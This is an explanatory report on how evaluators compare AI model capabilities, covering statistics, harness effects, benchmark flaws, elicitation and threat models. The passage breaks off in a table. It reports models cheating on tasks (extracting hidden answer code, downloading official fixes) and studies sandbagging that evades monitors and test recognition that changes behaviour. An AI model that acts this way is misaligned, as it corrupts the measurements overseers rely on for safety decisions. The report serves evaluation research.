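An index can completely miss an improvement in a skill that its benchmarks don't test. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so a model could become much better at breaking into computers without any direct effect on its score. Epoch therefore calculates a separate cyber index, with 34 additional benchmarks, as well as indices for mathematics and software engineering. Comparing these with the general score can show whether a model is unusually strong or weak in one domain. For example, a model with a general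 score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

These separate indices are useful for finding one-off jumps but not for comparing how fast different fields improve, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall rate as the general index. If cybersecurity skills had improved twice as fast as everything else for two years, the long-run slope of the cyber index wouldn't show it. To detect that, an evaluator would need a measure with its own units, such as AISI's task lengths.

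Even a cyber index combines skills that can advance separately. The benchmarks behind Epoch's seven-month figure for Mythos Preview mostly test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Finding unknown weaknesses is a different skill, and Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. Companies with access to the model did report many more weaknesses, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much money. The seven-month lead therefore applies to exploitation and may not hold for cyberattacks in general.

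Tracking each dangerous skill separately avoids this averaging but depends on someone keeping every test up to date. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* tracks nine such skills, including persuasion, cyber-offence and a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, and fits a separate curve to the best results on each. In April 2026, three of the nine (chemical weapons, persuasion and self-copying) had gone 13 months without a new best score. This could mean that newer models were no better or that nobody had recorded their results. An evaluator can't tell which from a curve fitted to the old scores, so a jump in one of those skills could have gone unnoticed for more than a year.

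## When is a difference in scores real?

A new model can outscore an old one because it is more capable, because it was lucky, or because the test favoured it. Evaluators have to rule out luck and a biased test before they can treat a higher score as evidence about safety. Collecting more data can reduce the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a bias in the test.

### Comparing two models task by task

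Suppose model A solves 120 of 200 tasks and model B solves 132, so B leads by 6 percentage points (66% to 60%). Another 200 tasks of the same kind would probably give a different gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool and gives formulas for how much the gap might vary.

The simpler formula treats the two results as separate samples. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of a pass-or-fail score s on n tasks is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the errors of the two models combine as follows:

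SE(unpaired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

In the example, the standard error of the gap is 4.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap. That gives 6 points plus or minus about 9, so B could be well ahead of A or slightly behind.

That calculation ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. Suppose both solved 112 of them and neither solved 60. These 172 tasks don't help to show which model is better. Of the other 28, B alone solved 20 and A alone solved 8. If b and c are these two counts, Miller's formula for paired results becomes:

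SE(paired) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error falls to 2.6 points, and the interval narrows to about 1 to 11 points. The same results now show that B is ahead, although its lead may be very small.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a related test of whether a modified model has got worse, which works equally well for improvements. It uses only the tasks on which the two models' results differ. If A and B were equally good, B would have a 50% chance of winning each of these 28 tasks, and would win 20 or more of them only 1.8% of the time.

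To do this, evaluators need each model's result on every task, but published tables usually give only totals. They also need to allow for related tasks, such as ten questions about the same passage, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. When Miller corrected for this on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the standard error tripled.

A model's score also varies from one run to the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which ten runs of an unchanged set-up on the programming test SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Evaluators can reduce this variation by having the model attempt each task several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest gap that evaluators can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further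 repeats help less and less, because they don't reduce the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. Miller advises against making the model's answers less random just to steady the score, since this changes the behaviour under test.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

If the 95% interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the models are equal, because the test may have been too small. Suppose the evaluator in the example had used only 50 tasks, with B alone solving five and A alone solving two. B would still lead by 6 points, but the interval would run from about −4 to 16. A developer that wanted its new model to look no better than the old one could get this result by running fewer tasks.

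To show that two models are about equal, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first declares a margin, which is the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the true gap is within it. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. The models pass if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error.)

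If the observed gap is exactly zero, the number of tasks needed is:

n = p × (1.645/m)²

Here m is the margin and p is the share of tasks that only one of the models solves. In the example p is 14%, or 28 tasks out of 200. With a margin of 2 points, n is 0.14 × (1.645/0.02)², or about 950 tasks. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval, which would raise the number to about 1,350.

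Even 950 tasks is an optimistic estimate, because two equally good models will rarely get exactly the same score. Singh (2026) allows for this in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* and arrives at 2,164 tasks. Singh says this gives equal models an 80% chance of passing, but that is true only of a test in one direction. Equal models would pass in both directions only about 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% would require about 3,000 tasks.

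Developers seldom meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model (one made smaller to run more cheaply) was as good as the original. None came with a margin stated in advance or the task-by-task results that an outsider would need to check the claim. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law-school admission test, was more careful. It tested for equivalence within 2 points on 1,037 questions but didn't attempt this on an official test with only 77.

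A comparison needs more tasks when the two models disagree more often, and a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more. Singh's compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on about 14% of questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but on only about 5% in GPQA, the science test, so MMLU needs 2,164 questions and GPQA needs 749. Two generations of frontier models probably disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy.

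Long programming tasks make it especially hard to show that two models score about the same. When Liu and Han ran the same model twice on 45 hard tasks of this kind, the outcome typically changed on 13% of them. At that rate, an evaluator who ran each task once per model would need nearly 900 tasks to show that two identical models were within 2 points of each other. Few sets of long tasks are close to that size.

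An evaluator who can't justify a particular margin can report the smallest margin the results support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For models A and B, that margin is 6 + 1.645 × 2.6, or about 10 points. Readers can then judge whether a possible 10-point gain is too much.

A gap can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models' results on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin. That margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but it would be hard to defend for a test of weapons knowledge.

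### Rules that require scores to be "no higher"

The EU's Code of Practice lets a company skip some outside testing if its new model scores no higher than a safe reference model, within a "negligible" margin of error. If the company compared raw scores, a new model exactly as capable as the reference model would score higher about half the time. If it checked only for a statistically significant increase, almost any model would pass if the test were small enough.

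The better approach is a one-sided equivalence test. The company declares a margin and shows that the upper end of the confidence interval for the new model's lead over the reference model is below it. With 200 tasks, a margin of 2 points and the two models differing on 14% of tasks, the new model would have to solve at least five fewer tasks than the reference to pass. The company would need a much larger test for a model with an equal score to pass.

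The rule is harder to satisfy when it covers many benchmarks, because the model has to pass every one. Suppose there are ten independent benchmarks with 2,164 tasks each. A new model exactly as capable as the reference would have an 80% chance of passing each benchmark but only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% would require about 4,700 tasks per benchmark. Results on real benchmarks tend to be correlated, so the number required would be lower, though still large.

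An evaluator who runs many tests for new capabilities risks false alarms. With 20 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model has gained nothing. One remedy is the Holm correction, which *NOLLI* uses. It ranks the results by how unlikely they would be by chance alone and applies the strictest standard to the least likely one. With 20 tests, the probability of that result would have to be below 0.25%, so the 1.8% result for model B wouldn't count.

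I think a correction this strict is a mistake in the first stage of testing for dangerous skills, because it makes evaluators more likely to miss a real gain. They can instead accept some false alarms and repeat any test that shows a gain, using new tasks, since a gain due to chance is unlikely to appear again.

### How much the harness matters

The harness around a model can change its score a great deal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the lower score came from its Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same basic interface. The higher score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

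The two best scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. At the maximum level in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

OpenAI had already found a likely explanation when it investigated the poor results of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

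OpenAI argues that evaluators should test models with the settings that customers use. This makes sense for finding out what a release will let people do, but less sense for comparing models from different companies, because each company's harness might help its own model by a different amount. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them separately.

A widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% exaggerated Astra's advance. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra led by 55 points instead of 92, which is still a huge advance.

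Evidence on the usual size of harness effects is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test. It adds that such gaps often exceed the 2 to 4 points that researchers report as an advance between models.

Some of the differences in scores between harnesses may be due to chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved one model's score by 27 points, but there were only 15 tasks, and chance alone could move the score by about 13 points. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used programming harnesses and repeated many of the runs. No harness was consistently best, and switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one.

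There were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the OpenCode harness than in the other two. The lower scores coincided with answers that hit a length limit, which OpenCode didn't continue. But on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of the other two. Large effects seem more likely when a harness loses something the model needs, as in the ARC-AGI-3 case, than when evaluators switch between two mature harnesses.

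A harness that suits one model better than another can create a false difference between them. *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that the harness's effect also varied between scientific fields. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) measured how dependable rankings were on 22 benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of particular model-and-harness combinations scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

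Adding tasks doesn't solve this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the highest possible reliability on one benchmark is:

maximum reliability = V / (V + W/h)

V is how much the models differ in ability, W is how much particular harnesses favour particular models, and h is the number of harnesses. If V and W are equal, the maximum reliability is 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimated that adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.1 on the benchmarks they studied.

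### When the scoring rule decides the result

A change in the scoring method can raise a model's score even when its responses stay the same. Singh scored the same responses to a set of mathematics questions twice, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from each response, and the model's score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If an evaluator used the first rule for an old model and the second for a new one, the difference would look like a major advance.

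Cheating creates a harder scoring problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

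METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated Sol's 50% time horizon under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The choice of rule determines whether Sol appears to have a new capability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. If horizons double every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about a year and a half.

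No rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating is fully satisfactory. Counting them as failures can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it may not be able to do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. It is best to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. Evaluators should also record the cheating separately, since finding a hidden answer can take skills that matter for cybersecurity.

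METR didn't consider any of the three estimates reliable. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research work, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This was a reasonable judgement given the evidence available, but the trend is weak support for it, because relying on the trend assumes there has been no jump, and the test was supposed to find out whether there had been one.

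### Flawed tasks and leaked answers

Many tasks in well-known benchmarks are faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved. At least six engineers reviewed each task. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they didn't use a function name that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

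The faulty tasks made up about 16% of the full set of 500. A model that solved all the tasks except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and faulty tasks accounted for most of the 19 points between that score and 100%.

OpenAI also found that all the models it checked, from three companies, had seen some of the benchmark's problems or solutions in training. For example, GPT-5.2 could reproduce the exact fix for one task from a short hint. This contamination is especially harmful to a comparison because a newer model may have seen more of the answers than an older one, whereas a fault that affects both models equally may leave their order unchanged.

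OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, others accepted unfinished work, and some instructions were incomplete or misleading. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable as written. That is roughly consistent with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks with tests that are too lenient.

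The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can't score 80% without passing some of them. Lenient tests may explain some of those passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes). Liu and Han had similar trouble with SWE-bench Verified. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

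Benchmark problems can contain errors even when experts write them from scratch and keep them private. Problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, can take a specialist hours or days. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so the old rankings were more trustworthy than the old scores. Comparing a new model's corrected score with an older model's original score would show a false gain, so Epoch reran a selection of earlier models.

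A benchmark that is hidden from the public may still be available to one developer. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but a rival has reason to prefer a comparison on problems that neither company has seen.

### Saturated tests

Even very difficult benchmarks can become saturated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. FrontierMath's hardest tier has only 43 problems, each worth more than 2 percentage points, so Astra's successor could solve at most one more.

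A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability. A model that solves all of 50 tasks could have a true success rate of 94% on tasks of that kind, and its score doesn't show how well it would do on harder tasks. If the reference model scores 100%, the new model can't score higher, so it will pass a "no higher" rule even if it is much more capable. Evaluators should exclude a saturated benchmark from the comparison instead of counting it as evidence that the two models are equally capable.

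METR's tasks have a similar limit. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks that long, so a handful of results can change the estimate substantially. Even Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours had an interval of 5 to 40 hours. That range spans three doublings, or a year of progress if horizons double every four months. A test this imprecise could miss a substantial jump or falsely indicate one.

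### A protocol for a fair comparison

An evaluator can deal with most of these problems by following six steps.

1. Before testing, write down the baseline models, the benchmarks, the margin and the rule for scoring cheating. This costs little in itself, but the margin determines the size of the test. By Singh's figures for MMLU, a 3-point margin takes 962 questions, a 2-point margin 2,164 and a 1-point margin 8,656.

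2. Run every model, including the old ones, on the same tasks with the same harness, tools and computing budget. Each baseline can cost as much to run as the new model. Astra's 62.7% run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000, so adding three baselines at that price would bring the total to over $100,000. Developers also have to keep old models available.

3. Have each model attempt every task several times. Four attempts cost four times as much as one. In an example of Miller's, they halve the variance (the square of the standard error).

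4. Do a second set of runs with each model in the harness and settings that suit it best. This requires skilled engineers as well as more computing. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The old models need the same care as the new one, or the comparison will favour the new one. ARC Prize's runs of Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses cost about $360,000 in total.

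5. Include new tasks that no developer has seen. These need experts to write them and sometimes to grade the answers. For one set of mathematical proofs, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes graders meeting at Harvard for two days of intensive review. To set a human standard for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 people and paid $115 for each 90-minute session, or at least $57,500 if everyone attended once. Evaluators will also have to replace tasks over time, because developers may learn what is in them.

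6. Check the tasks and the models' work, including successes. OpenAI had five engineers review each of the 286 SWE-bench Pro tasks that its software had flagged, which meant 1,430 individual reviews. Checking only failures is cheaper but will miss cheating and tests that accept bad work.

The runs in steps 2 and 4 can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an old model scores 60% and a new one 66% in the shared harness, but 70% and 69% when each performs at its best. The new model performs better in a basic harness, but it may not let a skilled user do anything new. The second comparison is more relevant to a release decision, provided the evaluators did get the best out of both models.

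Few evaluators can afford to run the full protocol on every benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading tasks over several benchmarks could cut the cost of ranking models by up to 83%, but a combined ranking can hide a gain in one dangerous skill. A better way to save money is to screen broadly with cheap tests and keep the full protocol for skills where a gain could change the release decision.

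## Could a model do more than its tests show?

Even a test scored without errors measures only what evaluators manage to get a model to do. A model that breaks into a practice server has that ability, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have needed a better prompt, another tool or more time. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, even when the developer runs the test. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that outsiders with better software, more computing power or different ideas about the model's strengths may get more out of it than the developer did. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful ability.

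### How unequal effort distorts a comparison

The difference between what a model could do and what evaluators measure is its elicitation gap. Like other shared errors, equal gaps cancel out of a comparison, but unequal ones don't:

measured lead = true lead − (new model's gap − old model's gap)

Evaluators may have only days with a new model, while users have had months to learn what an old one can do and to share the prompts and software that work. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

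These invented figures show how unequal effort can hide a jump or create a false one:

| Effort | Old model: true ability | Old model: score | New model: true ability | New model: score | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of experience with the old model, three days with the new one | 60% | 58% | 75% | 60% | 2 points |
| Default settings for the old model, weeks of tuning for the new one | 70% | 55% | 70% | 68% | 13 points |

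Outside evaluators with brief access are more likely to miss a jump in capability, and a developer that wants to advertise its new model is more likely to report a false one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some tasks, differences in elicitation (how testers draw out a model's abilities) mattered much more than differences between model versions.

### Prompts and tools

A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found this when measuring how well models could tell test conversations from real ones. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. When Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model, measured ability rose by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores of three successive OpenAI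 models rose by a total of 0.05, from 0.78 to 0.83, so badly matched questions could hide more than a generation of progress. The old questions still worked well for GPT-5.4, and there was no way to know in advance which models they would suit.

Access to tools can change which model scores higher. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), an online post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, lists scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.4 Pro 44.4% to 42.7%. With tools such as web search, GPT-5.4 Pro led 58.7% to 51.4%. Each company used its own tools and harness, so differences between the models may not explain the whole change.

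### Repeated attempts

Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A weaker model can look better than a stronger one if evaluators give it more attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 72% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, while a model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance in five attempts.

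Developers use different numbers of attempts. A Future of Life Institute review from late 2025 lists five per task for one of Anthropic's virology tests, 12 for some of OpenAI's cyber tests and 10 to 50 for Google DeepMind's. The tests differ, but an outsider comparing the headline results could easily mistake the effect of extra attempts for greater ability.

The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on whether anyone can tell which attempt worked. In a 2026 AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit up to 999 answers to each task. Repeated submissions raised scores on all five benchmarks in this part of the study. Telling the model whether each answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has succeeded, but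 someone doing laboratory work may not find out for days that a step has failed.

### Computing budget at run time

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task. McFadyen and colleagues gave their six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, roughly ten to a thousand times the usual limits, and had the software summarise earlier work when the record grew too long. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and TerminalBench (tasks in a computer's command line) kept rising as the models used tokens well beyond the usual limits. The FrontierMath result is less certain because the researchers used only 12 problems.

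Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates the relationship for cybersecurity and software tasks:

tokens needed ∝ (time a skilled person needs)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1

If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, a ten-hour task should take 10 to 20 million, though individual tasks vary considerably. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would stop the model before it could finish the longer task, even if it had the ability. In AISI's tests, no model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

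The token limit therefore has a large effect on estimates of what models can do. The best models' 80% time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, enough to shorten a doubling time of 4.8 months to 3 months.

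Evaluators can miss a jump in capability even if they give the old and new models the same token budget, because newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. And on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

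### Further training

Developers and users can also improve a model after its main training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measured such improvements by their "compute-equivalent gain". For a model trained with computing power C and then improved, the gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated computing power needed to train a model that scores as well without the improvement.

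For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so on those tests, learning to use tools improved the small model more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power would have.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain on selected tests | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
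|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9 | none | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a second model | more than 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 5 for most of the techniques they reviewed. They based the estimates on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single one. A gain on one kind of test also didn't mean the model was better at everything.

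These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers train current models to reason step by step and use tools, so the models' baseline scores already include many of the gains. For today's models, AISI's measurements of how scores change with the amount of computing used at run time are more useful than a single multiplier for each technique.

Davidson and colleagues found that further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, which means many more people can improve a model than can build one. The developer of an open-weight model can't stop them. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data may not keep them from adding dangerous capabilities. AISI found that such filtering worked in open-weight models of proteins, but that its effects might not survive further training. OpenAI tested for this problem by training its own open-weight models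 for dangerous tasks before releasing them.

### GPT-5.2 Pro and its missing safety results

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, on 11 December 2025 without its own system card. Mahajan discovered by accident how well it did in biology. According to the post, Mahajan meant to run LAB-Bench on the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking but ran it on Pro instead, which cost $6,000.

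Pro scored 78.3% without tools on Fig-QA, the part of LAB-Bench about figures in biology papers. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released eight weeks later, got a similar score with tools. The post estimated that for about two months Pro had led on at least some biology tasks with possible harmful uses, with no published safety results.

According to a later correction, Pro is probably the same underlying model as GPT-5.2 Thinking, with software that uses more computing power at run time. OpenAI's tests of Thinking would be good evidence about Pro if they used a similar amount of computing power, but they could have understated Pro's abilities if they used less. OpenAI may also have tested Pro without publishing the results. It had tested GPT-5 Pro on biology because the standard version was near a capability threshold and extra computing power could raise its scores.

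A single test of reading figures is weak evidence of danger. But customers could buy a stronger system than the one covered by the published safety results, and outsiders could not tell how much stronger it was.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it could solve 75 of 100 tasks but deliberately failed 15 of those, it would score the same as a model that could solve only 60. Evaluators would then underestimate its lead over an older model that had done its best.

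*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates. A developer that relies only on such tests to show that its model lacks a dangerous skill is therefore assuming that the model cooperated.

Models can deliberately underperform when told to. OpenAI reports that Astra could do this without its monitors detecting it, and CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) describes a similar finding by AISI for some earlier models. These results don't show how often a model would deliberately underperform without being asked.

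### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Suppose an old model and a new one both misbehave in 10% of the situations they take to be real and never in those they recognise as tests. If the old model recognises 30% of the tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 7% of them. If the new model recognises 50%, they will see it misbehave in 5%. The new model will look safer even though both behave the same way in real use.

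Li and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, measured this awareness by asking 12 models to rate how test-like each conversation seemed in a mixture of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

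These scores show whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would notice one unprompted or act on what it noticed. The method also assumes the model answers honestly. Small differences between models' scores are unreliable, because the results depended partly on which AI model had written the replies in the real conversations.

Evaluators can also look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it is aware of being tested. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. OpenAI's and Apollo's rates aren't comparable because they come from different tests. Both sets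 of rates may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

OpenAI checked whether this awareness explained Astra's better behaviour. Across all tasks, Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer. So stated awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

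Apollo was more cautious about its own tests and said that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra either way. In its simulated cyber tests, AISI also found that Astra often considered whether the tests were real, but AISI couldn't tell how much this affected the model's actions.

### What evaluators can do

The best-supported remedy is to test both models over the same wide range of budgets and publish a curve of score against budget. METR (2026) suggests that a single score is enough if extra spending makes little difference. Otherwise, the measure has to take spending into account, as another set of invented figures shows:

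| Tokens per task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 41% |
| 10 million | 48% | 56% |
| 50 million | 50% | 70% |

An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would report that the new model leads by one point instead of 20. The new model's score is still rising quickly at 50 million tokens, so even 20 points may understate its lead.

Testing with larger token budgets is expensive. Running AISI's 71 cyber tasks five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 17.75 billion tokens per model. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs.

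Even when both models get the same token budget, evaluators have to try any new prompt, tool or training method on the old model too. If it helps both models equally, the gain comes from the technique, and people may already be able to get it from the old model that is on sale.

Testing effort should also match the threat. The European Commission's Code of Practice requires companies to match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and to test it with the tools it is likely to have in ordinary use. A lone amateur and a well-funded criminal group would therefore call for different testing budgets, and a curve can show what each might achieve.

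Evaluators can test versions without safeguards so that refusals don't lower the score. Anthropic and OpenAI did this, according to the Future of Life Institute's review. Five of the eight developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) reported no elicitation methods, though they may have used some without saying so. A version without safeguards can still score below its actual ability if the prompt is poor or the model deliberately underperforms.

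If a dangerous skill doesn't appear even after evaluators have trained the model to show it, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks it, although *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model aware of the training might still hold back. When a model may have recognised a test, evaluators can publish its awareness score with the results, as Li and colleagues advise, but this only warns readers about the problem.

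None of these methods can cover techniques that people invent after a model's release. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, which would require protective measures before a model reached the level considered dangerous. The Code of Practice now requires a safety margin that allows for inadequate elicitation and later improvements, but it doesn't specify the margin's size.

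A developer could set the margin by looking at how much earlier models improved after release. If a test score of 60% is the danger level and users typically raise scores by 12 points within a year, the developer could require safeguards once a model scores 48%. It would also need to test again when the model gets new tools or someone publishes a better technique, as AISI recommended in 2024. A margin based on older models could still be too small, because AISI's results suggest that newer models gain more from extra computing.

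## When does a new capability create a new safety risk?

To find out whether a new capability weakens a constraint on a path to harm, evaluators write a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the capability could lead to that harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers first choose a broad danger, such as biological weapons. They then work with specialists to describe specific scenarios, usually based on past cases and expected model capabilities.

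### Finding the bottleneck

Suppose an attack has four stages, and the attackers who reach each stage get through it with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.5, respectively. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%. The second stage is the bottleneck, because it stops 95% of the attackers who reach it.

| What the new model changes | Chance that the attack succeeds |
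|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% |
| First stage, from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.9% |
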